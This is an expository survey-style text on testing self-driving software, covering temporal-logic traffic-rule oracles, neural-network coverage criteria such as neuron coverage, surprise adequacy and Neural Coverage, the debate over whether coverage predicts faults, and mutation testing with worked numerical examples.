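Traffic law covers behaviour that distances cannot, such as driving through a red light on an empty road. To check a rule automatically, engineers can write it in temporal logic, a notation for how conditions must hold over time. Let d be the distance from the car's front bumper to the stop line, positive while the car is short of the line. The rule against crossing on red is then:

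G((red ∧ d > 0) → ((d > 0) W ¬red))

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W means that the condition before it must stay true until the condition after it becomes true, if it ever does. In words, whenever the light is red and the car is short of the line, the car must stay short of it until the light is no longer red.

Suppose the light turns red when the car is 12 metres from the stop line. If the car stops 1 metre short and waits, it satisfies the formula. A car that rolls 30 centimetres over the line violates the formula, and so does one that crosses the junction at full speed. To tell these cases apart, a tester can record the smallest value of d while the light was red: 1 metre in the first case, −0.3 metres in the second and a much lower number in the third. A search program can then look for scenarios that lower this number.

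The formula makes no exception for a police officer who waves the car through. A developer can add that exception and others, but a rule such as "drive with due care" has no obvious translation into a formula. The tester also needs a reliable record of the light's colour and the car's position, which a simulator supplies exactly but a road recording may not. On the same test recordings, the human drivers averaged 0.97 rather than 1.00 for obeying traffic lights, so either a few of them broke the rule or the automatic check misjudged them. A car that never moves satisfies the formula, so a test must also require the car to make progress.

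Testers also can't tell from the number of violations alone how many faults the software has, because fifty reported collisions could come from one fault or from many. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) notes that DriveFuzz, AV-Fuzzer and LawBreaker, three tools that search for failures, use oracles to identify violations, but that two collisions may arise from different interactions between road users.

### Invalid tests and unavoidable crashes

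A sound oracle can still give a misleading result if the test itself is unfair. *DeepTest* enlarged some pictures up to six times, which would leave only a small patch of the road in view. The human driver's steering angle for the whole scene may mean little for such a picture. Riccio and colleagues observe that the border between valid and invalid inputs is often blurred. For example, a picture with a little fog is valid and a completely white one isn't, but nobody can say exactly how much fog makes the road too faint for a fair test.

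Scenarios can be invalid too. Yousefizadeh's team found that the ordinary genetic algorithm and random testing often placed objects so that they overlapped, which made the simulator stop at once. These cases are easy to discard, but it is harder to judge whether a scenario that runs could plausibly happen. To do this, the team measured how much each scenario differed from about 800 situations recorded in earlier drives. Their search gave lower scores to scenarios that were far from all the recorded situations, and in some runs it also used those situations as starting points.

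With both measures in use, the tests were 47% closer to the recorded situations, but the number of distinct cases fell by 34% and the average disagreement between versions fell by 35%. The lost cases may have included both absurd situations and rare but real dangers. The recorded drives also took place in CARLA, so closeness to them shows only that a test resembles other simulated drives.

Even in a realistic scenario, a crash may not be the car's fault. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. Even if the car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 kilometres per hour. An oracle that only records collisions gives the same result for this car as for one that never brakes and hits the pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour.

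EPDMS counts only at-fault collisions, but the car's mistake may have come earlier than the last second before the crash. For example, a car doing 50 alongside a row of parked vans perhaps should have been going slower. Comparing two versions of the software can help, because a crash that either version avoids was avoidable. If both crash, the tester still doesn't know whether the crash could have been avoided.

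### Checking automatic oracles against people

People are the usual authority on good driving, so some researchers measure how often an automatic oracle agrees with them. Song, Li and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of planned paths, each with a human driver's path and an alternative, and trained a vision-language model to choose the better one. The model matched the human judgement on 76% of the test pairs, more often than EPDMS did.

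The human judgements all came from the paper's main author, who labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those too ambiguous to call. The team had also picked situations in which they expected EPDMS to misjudge, so the comparison does not measure its error rate in ordinary driving. The labels favoured the human driver's path in 912 of the test pairs, so always choosing that path would score 78%, slightly more than the trained model. The model's input didn't identify the human path, but part of its training favoured that path, because the team assumed it was better in pairs that traded lane keeping against progress instead of labelling each one. A model might therefore score well by recognising human-like driving without identifying why it suits the situation.

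The same team asked GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge the pairs that differed only in progress. Given instructions based on the author's labelling guide, GPT-5 made the same choice as the author in 82% of these pairs.

Studies have reported much higher agreement, but on easier tasks. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V3 agreed almost perfectly with human graders (kappa 0.96). The model compared written answers about driving videos with a written reference answer, which requires no judgement about how a car should drive.

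False alarms matter as well as agreement, because most driving is uneventful. *LSRE* (2025) describes a learned detector built to warn the car of unsafe situations in real time. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the detector wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes' worth. Smoothing the warnings over time cut this to 0.98%, about 18 seconds. A test oracle that checked whole drives would have the same problem with false alarms.

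A language model can also write the oracle for a separate program to apply. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies across software testing in general, found this approach in 65 of them, while in 16 the model itself gave the verdict. For driving, a model might turn a paragraph of the highway code into a formula like the one for red lights. An engineer can read and correct the formula once, after which it always gives the same verdict on the same recording.

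## Coverage measured inside the neural network

An oracle determines whether a single test passes, but testers also need to know when they have enough tests. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so researchers have proposed adequacy criteria based on the number that each of the network's units, or neurons, outputs for each test image.

These criteria are all based on the assumption that different activity inside a network corresponds to different behaviour. If so, tests that produce more kinds of activity should be more likely to expose an error, but experiments have often failed to confirm this.

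To compare the criteria, suppose a layer has four neurons and a tester runs three road images, A, B and C, through the network. On the training images, every neuron's output stayed between −1 and 1.

| Image | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the earliest of these criteria. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

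NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of tests and N is the set of neurons. (The paper's printed formula has "for all x", but the accompanying text makes clear that one input is enough.) In the toy layer with t = 0, the tests activate n₁, n₂ and n₄, so coverage is 75%. Coverage falls to 50% with t = 0.5 and to 25% with t = 1.

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect its own feature and that a neuron with a low output has little influence on later layers. As evidence, Pei's team ran pairs of handwritten digits through a network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

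The team's own example shows a weakness in neuron coverage, however. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and mistakes a clown for a car, because ordinary test images rarely activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. If the tests already include an ordinary face and a red car, both neurons have been activated, so adding the clown does not raise coverage.

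DeepXplore also generates inputs for differential testing. It starts from a seed image that all the networks under comparison put in the same class c. It picks one network, Fⱼ, and a neuron n that no test has activated yet, then changes the image x to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that the image belongs to class c, and fₙ(x) is the neuron's output. The first two terms favour images that change the chosen network's classification but not those of the other networks. The last term favours images that bring the inactive neuron's output closer to its threshold. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims.

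DeepXplore increases this sum by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the sum, adjusts the image slightly to increase it, and repeats until the networks disagree. Training works similarly but changes the weights instead of the images. To keep the images realistic, the tester allows only certain changes, such as making the whole picture brighter or darker, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

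Pei's team tried this on three steering networks based on DAVE-2, a design from the chip company Nvidia, and trained them on Udacity's road images. Starting from 2,000 seed images, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the first, second and third network's output, respectively, differed from the others'. One network steered left along a guardrail but steered right when the image was slightly darker. The team describes this as a crash, although the test was offline and no car moved.

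Running each steering network on ten random road images executed all of its code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Neuron coverage therefore seems much more demanding than code coverage, although DeepXplore could reach 100% neuron coverage on these networks in about 12 seconds, starting from 12 seeds. That 100% excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

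The team ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. Including the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in one run. The team considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse. They measured diversity as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its seed, but in this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the picture. A higher score therefore mostly means a larger change in brightness, which is weak evidence that the tests found different faults.

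### Ranges and rankings

A single threshold treats an output of 0.6 the same as one of 60. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five finer criteria. For three of them, testers first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output.

In k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

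KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

With four sections per neuron, the toy tests cover two sections of n₁, one of n₂, one of n₃ and two of n₄, which is 6 out of 16, or 37.5%. With two sections per neuron, the same tests cover 6 out of 8, or 75%.

The output of 1.3 from n₂ lies outside the training range, so it reaches no section. Two other criteria count such outputs:

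Boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 · |N|)

Strong activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their range) / |N|

The toy tests score 1/8 (12.5%) for boundary coverage and 1/4 (25%) for strong activation.

Ma's team call the training range the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and argue that faults can occur in both. An output outside the range suggests that an input is unusual, but the network may still handle it correctly. Full boundary coverage may also be impossible. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. If a ReLU neuron already output zero during training, no test can push its output below the training range.

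The remaining two criteria are based on ranking the neurons within each layer by how active they are. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In the toy layer, n₁ is the most active neuron for A and B, and n₂ is for C, so top-1 coverage is 50%. The two most active neurons are n₁ and n₂ for A and B, and n₂ and n₄ for C, so top-2 coverage is 75%. Top-k patterns counts the different combinations of the k most active neurons across the layers. In this example there are two patterns, whether k is 1 or 2.

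Ma's team tested these criteria with adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered in small ways to make a network misclassify them. On a digit-reading network called LeNet-4, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Some of that increase may come from doubling the number of images.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. When the team widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at each end, the boundary coverage of the ordinary test images fell from 9.1% to 0.7%. Top-k patterns had a different problem. On VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting images.

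### Combinations and MC/DC

Combinatorial testing, an established technique for ordinary software, offers a way to record the clown. For a layer, the tester treats each neuron as active or inactive and counts the combinations of states that occur among every group of t neurons:

Combinatorial coverage = (combinations seen) / (2ᵗ · number of groups of t neurons)

Four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, for a total of 24. With an activation threshold of 0, the toy tests produce 12 of them, or 50%. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million combinations for pairs and 1.3 billion for groups of three, and many of them may be impossible for any real image to produce.

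Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to networks, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the variant known as sign-sign coverage. To cover a pair consisting of a condition neuron i and a decision neuron j, the tester needs two inputs x₁ and x₂ such that

- neuron i has a different sign for x₁ and x₂,
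- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- neuron j has a different sign for x₁ and x₂.

Suppose the toy layer feeds a neuron d in the next layer, and d outputs −0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. Between A and B, n₄ is the only neuron in the toy layer that changes sign, and d changes sign too, so the tests cover the pair of n₄ and d. Between B and C, only n₁ changes sign, but d stays positive. Between A and C, both n₁ and n₄ change sign, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The tests therefore cover one of the four pairs that include d, or 25%.

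*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that requiring a sign change can be too strict, because an output can change a lot without crossing zero. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* therefore adds variants in which a large enough change in value can replace the sign change in the condition, the decision or both. The tester must decide how large a change counts. In experiments on image recognition, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) found that the variant using values for both had the highest coverage of the four, and that its coverage fell as networks got deeper. Testers therefore cannot directly use one network's coverage percentage as a target for another.

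Sign-sign coverage keeps the most attractive feature of MC/DC, evidence that one neuron influences another, but it requires a great deal of computation. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs, and it is difficult to change the sign of one neuron without disturbing the other 999 in its layer. In an example in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), ten new tests brought coverage to only about 0.003%. Allowing a chosen share of the condition neurons to change together raised it to 1.37% after ten tests, but sacrificed the independence that MC/DC is supposed to show. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left the MC/DC family out of its main experiments because of the computation required and ran only a small check on one image classifier.

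### Surprise adequacy

A tester can also measure how much the network's whole pattern of activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) call this difference "surprise" in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, and argue that a good test input should be surprising, but not too surprising. A road in unusual evening light might be a useful test, but random static would be too unusual to show how the network drives.

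There are two main ways to measure surprise, and both use a(x), the list of neuron outputs that an input x produces in a chosen layer. The likelihood-based measure estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a(x):

LSA(x) = −log[(1/m) · Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))]

The sum runs over m training inputs xᵢ. K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists of outputs match, so an input far from all the training data gets a small density and a high surprise.

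The distance-based measure is a ratio:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) − a(q)‖

Here p is the training input nearest to x in the class that the network assigned to x, and q is the training input nearest to p in any other class. The bars denote straight-line distance. An input scores high if it is far from its assigned class compared with the gap between classes.

Suppose the toy network sorts road images into "clear" and "blocked", and it labels B "clear". If the nearest clear training image has outputs (0.6, 0.5, −0.7, 0.5), its distance from B is 0.5. If the blocked image closest to that training image has outputs (0.0, 0.5, −0.7, −0.3), the gap between classes is 1.0, and the surprise of B is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. Because this ratio depends on classes, it does not apply directly to a network that outputs a steering angle.

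Surprise describes one input and has no upper limit. To turn it into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum surprise U, divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test:

Surprise coverage = (buckets reached) / m

With U = 2 and ten buckets, each bucket is 0.2 wide. If A, B and C have surprise values of 0.45, 0.5 and 1.3, they fall into two of the ten buckets, so coverage is 20%.

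Surprise coverage is higher when a set of tests ranges from familiar to strange. However, it would count two equally surprising inputs once, even if one was surprising because of fog and the other because of an overturned lorry. According to Kim, Feldt and Yoo's abstract, retraining on inputs sampled by surprise could improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. That supports using surprise to choose training data, which is different from using it to decide when to stop testing. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) left open whether surprise can locate the boundaries where a network's behaviour changes.

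### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that a neuron does not work like a statement in a program, because a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the result and neurons in a layer process features together. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it measures: the continuous outputs of neurons, the correlations between them, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and how densely they cluster. The other four are practical. The criterion should be able to use training data, run efficiently as matrix operations, update with little computation when a new test arrives, and have no settings for the tester to choose.

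Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented at a software-engineering conference in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary and how they vary together:

NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The outer sum runs over the layers, and mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l. Covariance is positive when the outputs of two neurons tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean.

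In the toy layer, the four variances add up to about 0.573 and the absolute covariances of the six pairs to about 0.553. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the layer contributes (0.573 + 2 × 0.553) / 16 = 0.105. The covariance of n₁ and n₂ (−0.24) is the largest in absolute value, because n₁ drops on image C while n₂ rises sharply.

Adding a test can reduce a variance, so Yuan's team updates the coverage only when a new input or batch would increase it.

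To compare criteria, they used sets of images whose ranking by diversity they considered obvious. One was the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. Another, of the same size, consisted of 100 of those images copied repeatedly with slight random noise. A third was made the same way but was ten times larger. Most of the older criteria gave the largest set the highest score. For one network, the large noisy set raised k-multisection coverage with 100 sections by 28.4 percentage points over the training data, while the ordinary images raised it by 8.5. NLC increased most for the ordinary images, by 1.03, compared with 0.47 for the large noisy set and 0.05 for the small one.

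The team also used each criterion to guide fuzzing, an automated search that repeatedly alters images and keeps those that raise coverage. On CIFAR-10, fuzzing guided by NLC produced 8,716 misclassified images out of 10,000 generated, compared with 4,730 for random changes.

### Costs, settings and the networks tested

Yuan's team timed the criteria on ResNet50 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They had first rewritten the older criteria to use matrix operations, which made the calculations over 100 times faster.

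| Criterion | What the tester chooses | Needs training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activation threshold | No | 2.3 s |
| k-multisection | Number of sections | Yes | 8.3 s |
| Boundary | Nothing, unless widening the range | Yes | 2.4 s |
| Strong activation | Nothing, unless widening the range | Yes | 2.3 s |
| Top-k coverage | k | No | 3.6 s |
| Top-k patterns | k | No | 431.5 s |
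| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Layer, maximum surprise, number of buckets | Yes | 37.3 s |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Layer, maximum surprise, number of buckets | Yes | 432.5 s |
| NLC | Nothing | Optional | 4.4 s |

Sign-sign coverage was too slow to time on networks of this size. Distance-based surprise also becomes impractical with a large training set, because each test requires a comparison with every training input. For ImageNet, with about a million training images, a single set of tests took more than 12 hours.

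A later version of surprise uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how neurons vary together, and summarises the training data in advance. It took 14.3 seconds on CIFAR-10, but it needs a covariance matrix over all the neurons for each class. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, with 27,560 neurons and 1,000 classes, the matrices would hold about 760 billion numbers.

The settings matter at least as much as the running time. Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images alone give ResNet50 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so the criterion cannot guide further testing at that setting. Some tools choose thresholds automatically. DNNCov, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), derives them from the training data and computes several criteria together, including the MC/DC variants. Choosing thresholds automatically saves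 work but does not establish that they separate safe from unsafe behaviour.

Few of the experiments involved driving. Pei's team and the *DeepTest* team tested neuron coverage on steering networks. Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested surprise adequacy on driving networks, among others. Ma's team evaluated their five criteria only on image classifiers, and the MC/DC measurements described above also come from image classifiers. Yuan's team tested NLC on image classifiers, a text classifier and networks that generate images.

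### Does NLC count as a coverage criterion?

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks three basic properties of coverage. Two of the five researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed in Yuan's experiments. Both therefore have a stake in the dispute, but the paper's main argument is simple enough to check by hand.

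A coverage criterion f should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score. If every test in X is also in Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). The score should not depend on the order in which the tests run. It should also have a known upper bound, so that a developer can set a target and tell how far the score is from it.

The threshold criteria have these properties because a neuron activated by one test still counts as activated when the tester adds more. NLC's formula lacks them because adding tests can lower the variance. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. If the tester adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, although the larger set contains every test in the smaller one and the new tests might be important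 boundary cases.

Yuan's rule of ignoring decreases prevents the drop but makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the two tests with ±10 run first, the score reaches 100 and the rule discards the other two. If the two tests with ±5 run first, they give a variance of 25, and adding the others raises it to 62.5.

To see how much the order matters, the critics shuffled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC for three image classifiers. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet, where VGG16 had the largest gap. Without shuffling, the score was identical every time, so a team could get a repeatable score by fixing the order. But that score would still depend partly on an arbitrary choice of order, and a difference of a few per cent between two test sets would mean little.

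NLC also has no maximum. Yuan's team acknowledge this and advise developers to make the value as large as they can. Kim and colleagues object that this advice doesn't show when to stop. They accept that developers rarely reach 100% coverage even for ordinary code, but a percentage at least shows how much remains.

The critics say that, as far as they could find, no earlier criterion fails in the same way. Cluster-based coverage may be an exception. This criterion, also in Yuan's comparison, counts groups of activations separated by more than a set distance. If a tool starts a new group whenever an output is more than 1 away from every existing group's starting point, outputs of 0, 0.9 and 1.8, in that order, form two groups. If 0.9 comes first, they form only one, because the other two outputs are both within 1 of it.

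Kim's team also question whether one sum can describe how neurons vary together. They give two covariance matrices for three neurons:

Σ₁ = [4 1 0; 1 4 1; 0 1 4]

Σ₂ = [4 0 2; 0 4 0; 2 0 4]

Semicolons separate the rows. In Σ₁ the middle neuron is correlated with both of the others, while in Σ₂ the outer two are correlated with each other and the middle one is independent. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC is the same for both. The formula also counts each covariance twice but each variance once.

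Adding up the layers creates another imbalance. In all the cases the critics measured, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the total barely reflected the other layers. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately, as tools for ordinary code do for files and functions. But one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so that neither is better overall.

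The critics suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. It is 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂, so it does distinguish them. The critics acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and leaves the problems of monotonicity, order and bounds unsolved. It is also zero whenever there are no more tests than neurons in the layer, or when any neuron's output never changes. The toy layer would score zero because three points cannot fill a four-dimensional volume.

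Kim's team also criticize Yuan's experiments for assuming that a test set must have higher coverage if it is more diverse or exposes more errors. They argue that a set of only rare cases might be diverse and find many errors but leave ordinary situations untested. This is a good reason not to define coverage by either quality.

Their counterexample on diversity is less convincing. They compared average histograms of neuron activity and found that noisy copies of 100 random images closely resembled the full test set. But a random sample usually has roughly the same averages as the whole set, even if it contains far less variety. In another check, adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers raised the number of deliberately altered networks that the tests detected from 44 to 46 out of 101.

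The critics concede that dividing continuous outputs with thresholds loses information, and they find Yuan's eight requirements valuable. They also accept that NLC can guide automatic test generation, where a search needs only a signal that one candidate is better than another, and they call Yuan's fuzzing experiment properly designed. They leave open whether a continuous criterion could be monotonic and independent of order, perhaps by measuring the volume of activity the tests have reached.

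## Whether coverage predicts faults, and the alternatives

Adding tests to raise coverage from 60% to 80% is useful only if test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Early experiments seemed to show that they do. In one, Ma's team added adversarial images to ordinary ones and coverage rose, but the rise may have come only from the larger number of images.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured the k-multisection coverage of ResNet-20, an image classifier. Coverage was 58.53% on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

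### Comparing test sets of the same size

In their main experiment, Chen's team studied seven coverage criteria on nine networks: six image classifiers, two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each network and each way of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 test sets with a fixed size of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. The correlation is 1 if ranking the sets by either measure gives the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated.

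Of 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4, which the team call moderate, in only one and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron-level criteria but reached 0.4 in only five combinations. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with moderate or stronger correlations for five of the nine networks.

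The two steering networks were Dave, which Pei's team had also used, and Chauffeur, from the Udacity competition. Chen's team altered road images by blocking out patches or changing the lighting.

| Criterion | Dave, patches | Dave, lighting | Chauffeur, patches | Chauffeur, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.19 | −0.86 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
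| k-multisection | −0.03 | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Boundary | 0.43 | −0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Strong activation | 0.53 | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

For Chauffeur, k-multisection coverage almost always fell as the number of altered images in a test set rose. A developer who chose the set with the highest coverage would have chosen the one with the fewest altered images. Surprise coverage ranked the sets almost perfectly in three of the four columns. This is partly to be expected, because surprise measures how far an input is from the training data, and the altered images were designed to differ from it.

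The team also built sets from ordinary images alone and compared each set's coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 showed no significant correlation, 13 showed a weak positive correlation and three showed a negative one. On the two steering networks, every correlation, including those for surprise coverage, was between −0.06 and 0.10.

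Chen's team attribute this to the small number of errors. Chauffeur's reported accuracy was 99.94%, so it would make fewer than one error on average in a random set of 1,000 images. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-32 got more than a quarter of the ordinary CIFAR-100 images wrong and its correlations were still only between −0.17 and 0.04. Random samples from one dataset resemble each other, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about test sets that differ more.

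Surprise coverage also depends on the maximum surprise the tester sets. Chen's team had set it to the highest surprise among all the test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of those inputs, the correlation for one common attack fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5, a digit classifier, and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. They found no guidance on how to choose the maximum.

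Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, published from 2019 to 2025. One of them, by Yan and others in 2024, is probably a later version of Chen's experiment, so it should not count as a replication. Another 2024 study, by Wang and others, found surprise coverage more indicative of natural errors than the neuron-level criteria. A 2025 study by Zhou and others measured error by broken metamorphic relations. Some criteria correlated with this measure, but the correlations did not hold across datasets, relations and test-set sizes.

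The figures for Dave and Chauffeur are still useful because none of the 19 studies has driving as its stated focus. However, both networks are old and small, and Chen's team tested them only offline.

### Adversarial images and natural errors

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and others, 2019) offers an explanation for why coverage looked so good in early experiments. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide a network's possible activity into many small regions. Li's team found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while the available natural images were spread very thinly across them. A tool that alters images to reach new regions will therefore produce misclassified images in almost any region it reaches. Guo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the tools found errors mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs,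 and that coverage did not correlate significantly with misclassification of natural images.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Harel-Canada and others tested whether neuron coverage is a useful target for generating tests. When they increased neuron coverage, the resulting tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to favour particular classes.

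To measure the last of these effects, researchers use output impartiality, which is highest when a network's predictions are spread evenly over the classes:

Impartiality = −Σ p(c) · log p(c) / log(number of classes)

Here p(c) is the share of tests that the network assigns to class c. With four classes, an even split scores 1. If the network labels 70% of the tests "car" and 10% each "lorry", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", the score is 0.68. If it labels everything "car", the score is 0. A test set like that could have high neuron coverage but reveal little about how the network confuses the other classes.

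The result applies to neuron coverage, not to every possible guide. Yuan's team, as described above, found many more misclassified images with NLC than with random changes. But Guo and colleagues also cite two comparisons from 2020 in which methods that attack the network directly found more errors than coverage-guided ones. Retraining on one method's images did not correct the errors the other found.

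Coverage is also a poor indicator of robustness, which is how well a network's answers withstand small changes to the input. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with established robustness scores and examined how both changed after retraining.

In Yan's study, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, both neuron-level criteria, rose as a test set included more classes, especially when the set had few to begin with. Low coverage might therefore be a sign that the tests leave out a whole kind of object, although counting the classes would be easier if the images are labelled.

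High neuron coverage offers little reassurance. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only in further tests. But coverage varies greatly with the network and the threshold. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through three digit classifiers and reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

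The network's own uncertainty is a simpler signal for choosing which unlabelled images people should check first. Two of the studies that Guo and colleagues list, from 2021 and 2022, found that it worked better than coverage. Wang's study found that distance-based surprise coverage worked better than uncertainty, so the choice is not settled.

### Mutation testing

A more direct way to judge a test set is to plant faults and count how many it detects. *DeepMutation* (2018) describes how mutation testing does this for ordinary software. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. The tests kill a mutant if its result differs from the original's, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, a mutant of the braking rule might replace "and" with "or". A test with an object in the lane five seconds from collision kills it, because the mutant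 brakes and the original does not.

This is harder with a trained network, because training twice on the same data can give two different networks. A single mutant might behave differently from a single original by chance. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, presented a tool that deals with this by training repeatedly. *DeepMetis* (2021), which builds on the tool, explains its procedure:

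1. Choose a mutation operator, which is a type of fault to plant. The DeepCrime team took theirs from studies of real faults that developers had reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub or described in interviews. The tool has 24 operators. Some damage the training data, for instance by giving examples the wrong labels. Others change the training program, for instance by lowering the learning rate or replacing the loss function.
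2. Train the original network 20 times and the mutant 20 times.
3. Run all the trained networks on the test set. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.
4. Repeat with different strengths of the same fault. For wrong labels, a binary search looks for the smallest share of changed labels that makes a detectable difference.
5. For each operator, take the versions of the fault that the training data can kill and calculate what share of them the test set kills too. The mutation score is the average over all operators.

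Suppose a network decides whether a road image contains a pedestrian, and the operator changes 10% of the training labels. On test set A, the 20 original networks average 95.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the 20 mutants average 94.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8. An ordinary t-test, used here for illustration, compares the difference with the variation between trainings:

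t = (95.0 − 94.0) / √(0.6²/20 + 0.8²/20) ≈ 4.5

Chance would very rarely produce a value this large, so test set A kills the mutant. Test set B contains only easy daylight pictures, and the averages on it are 97.0% and 96.8%. With the same standard deviations, t is about 0.9, which chance could easily explain, so the mutant survives.

If the training data kill four mutants, with 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% wrong labels, and test set A kills all but the 5% mutant, test set A scores 75% for this operator. If it also kills one of two killable mutants trained with a lower learning rate, it scores 50% for that operator, and its mutation score is the average, 62.5%. The surviving mutant with 5% wrong labels shows where the tests are too weak. *DeepMetis* generates new test inputs to kill such survivors.

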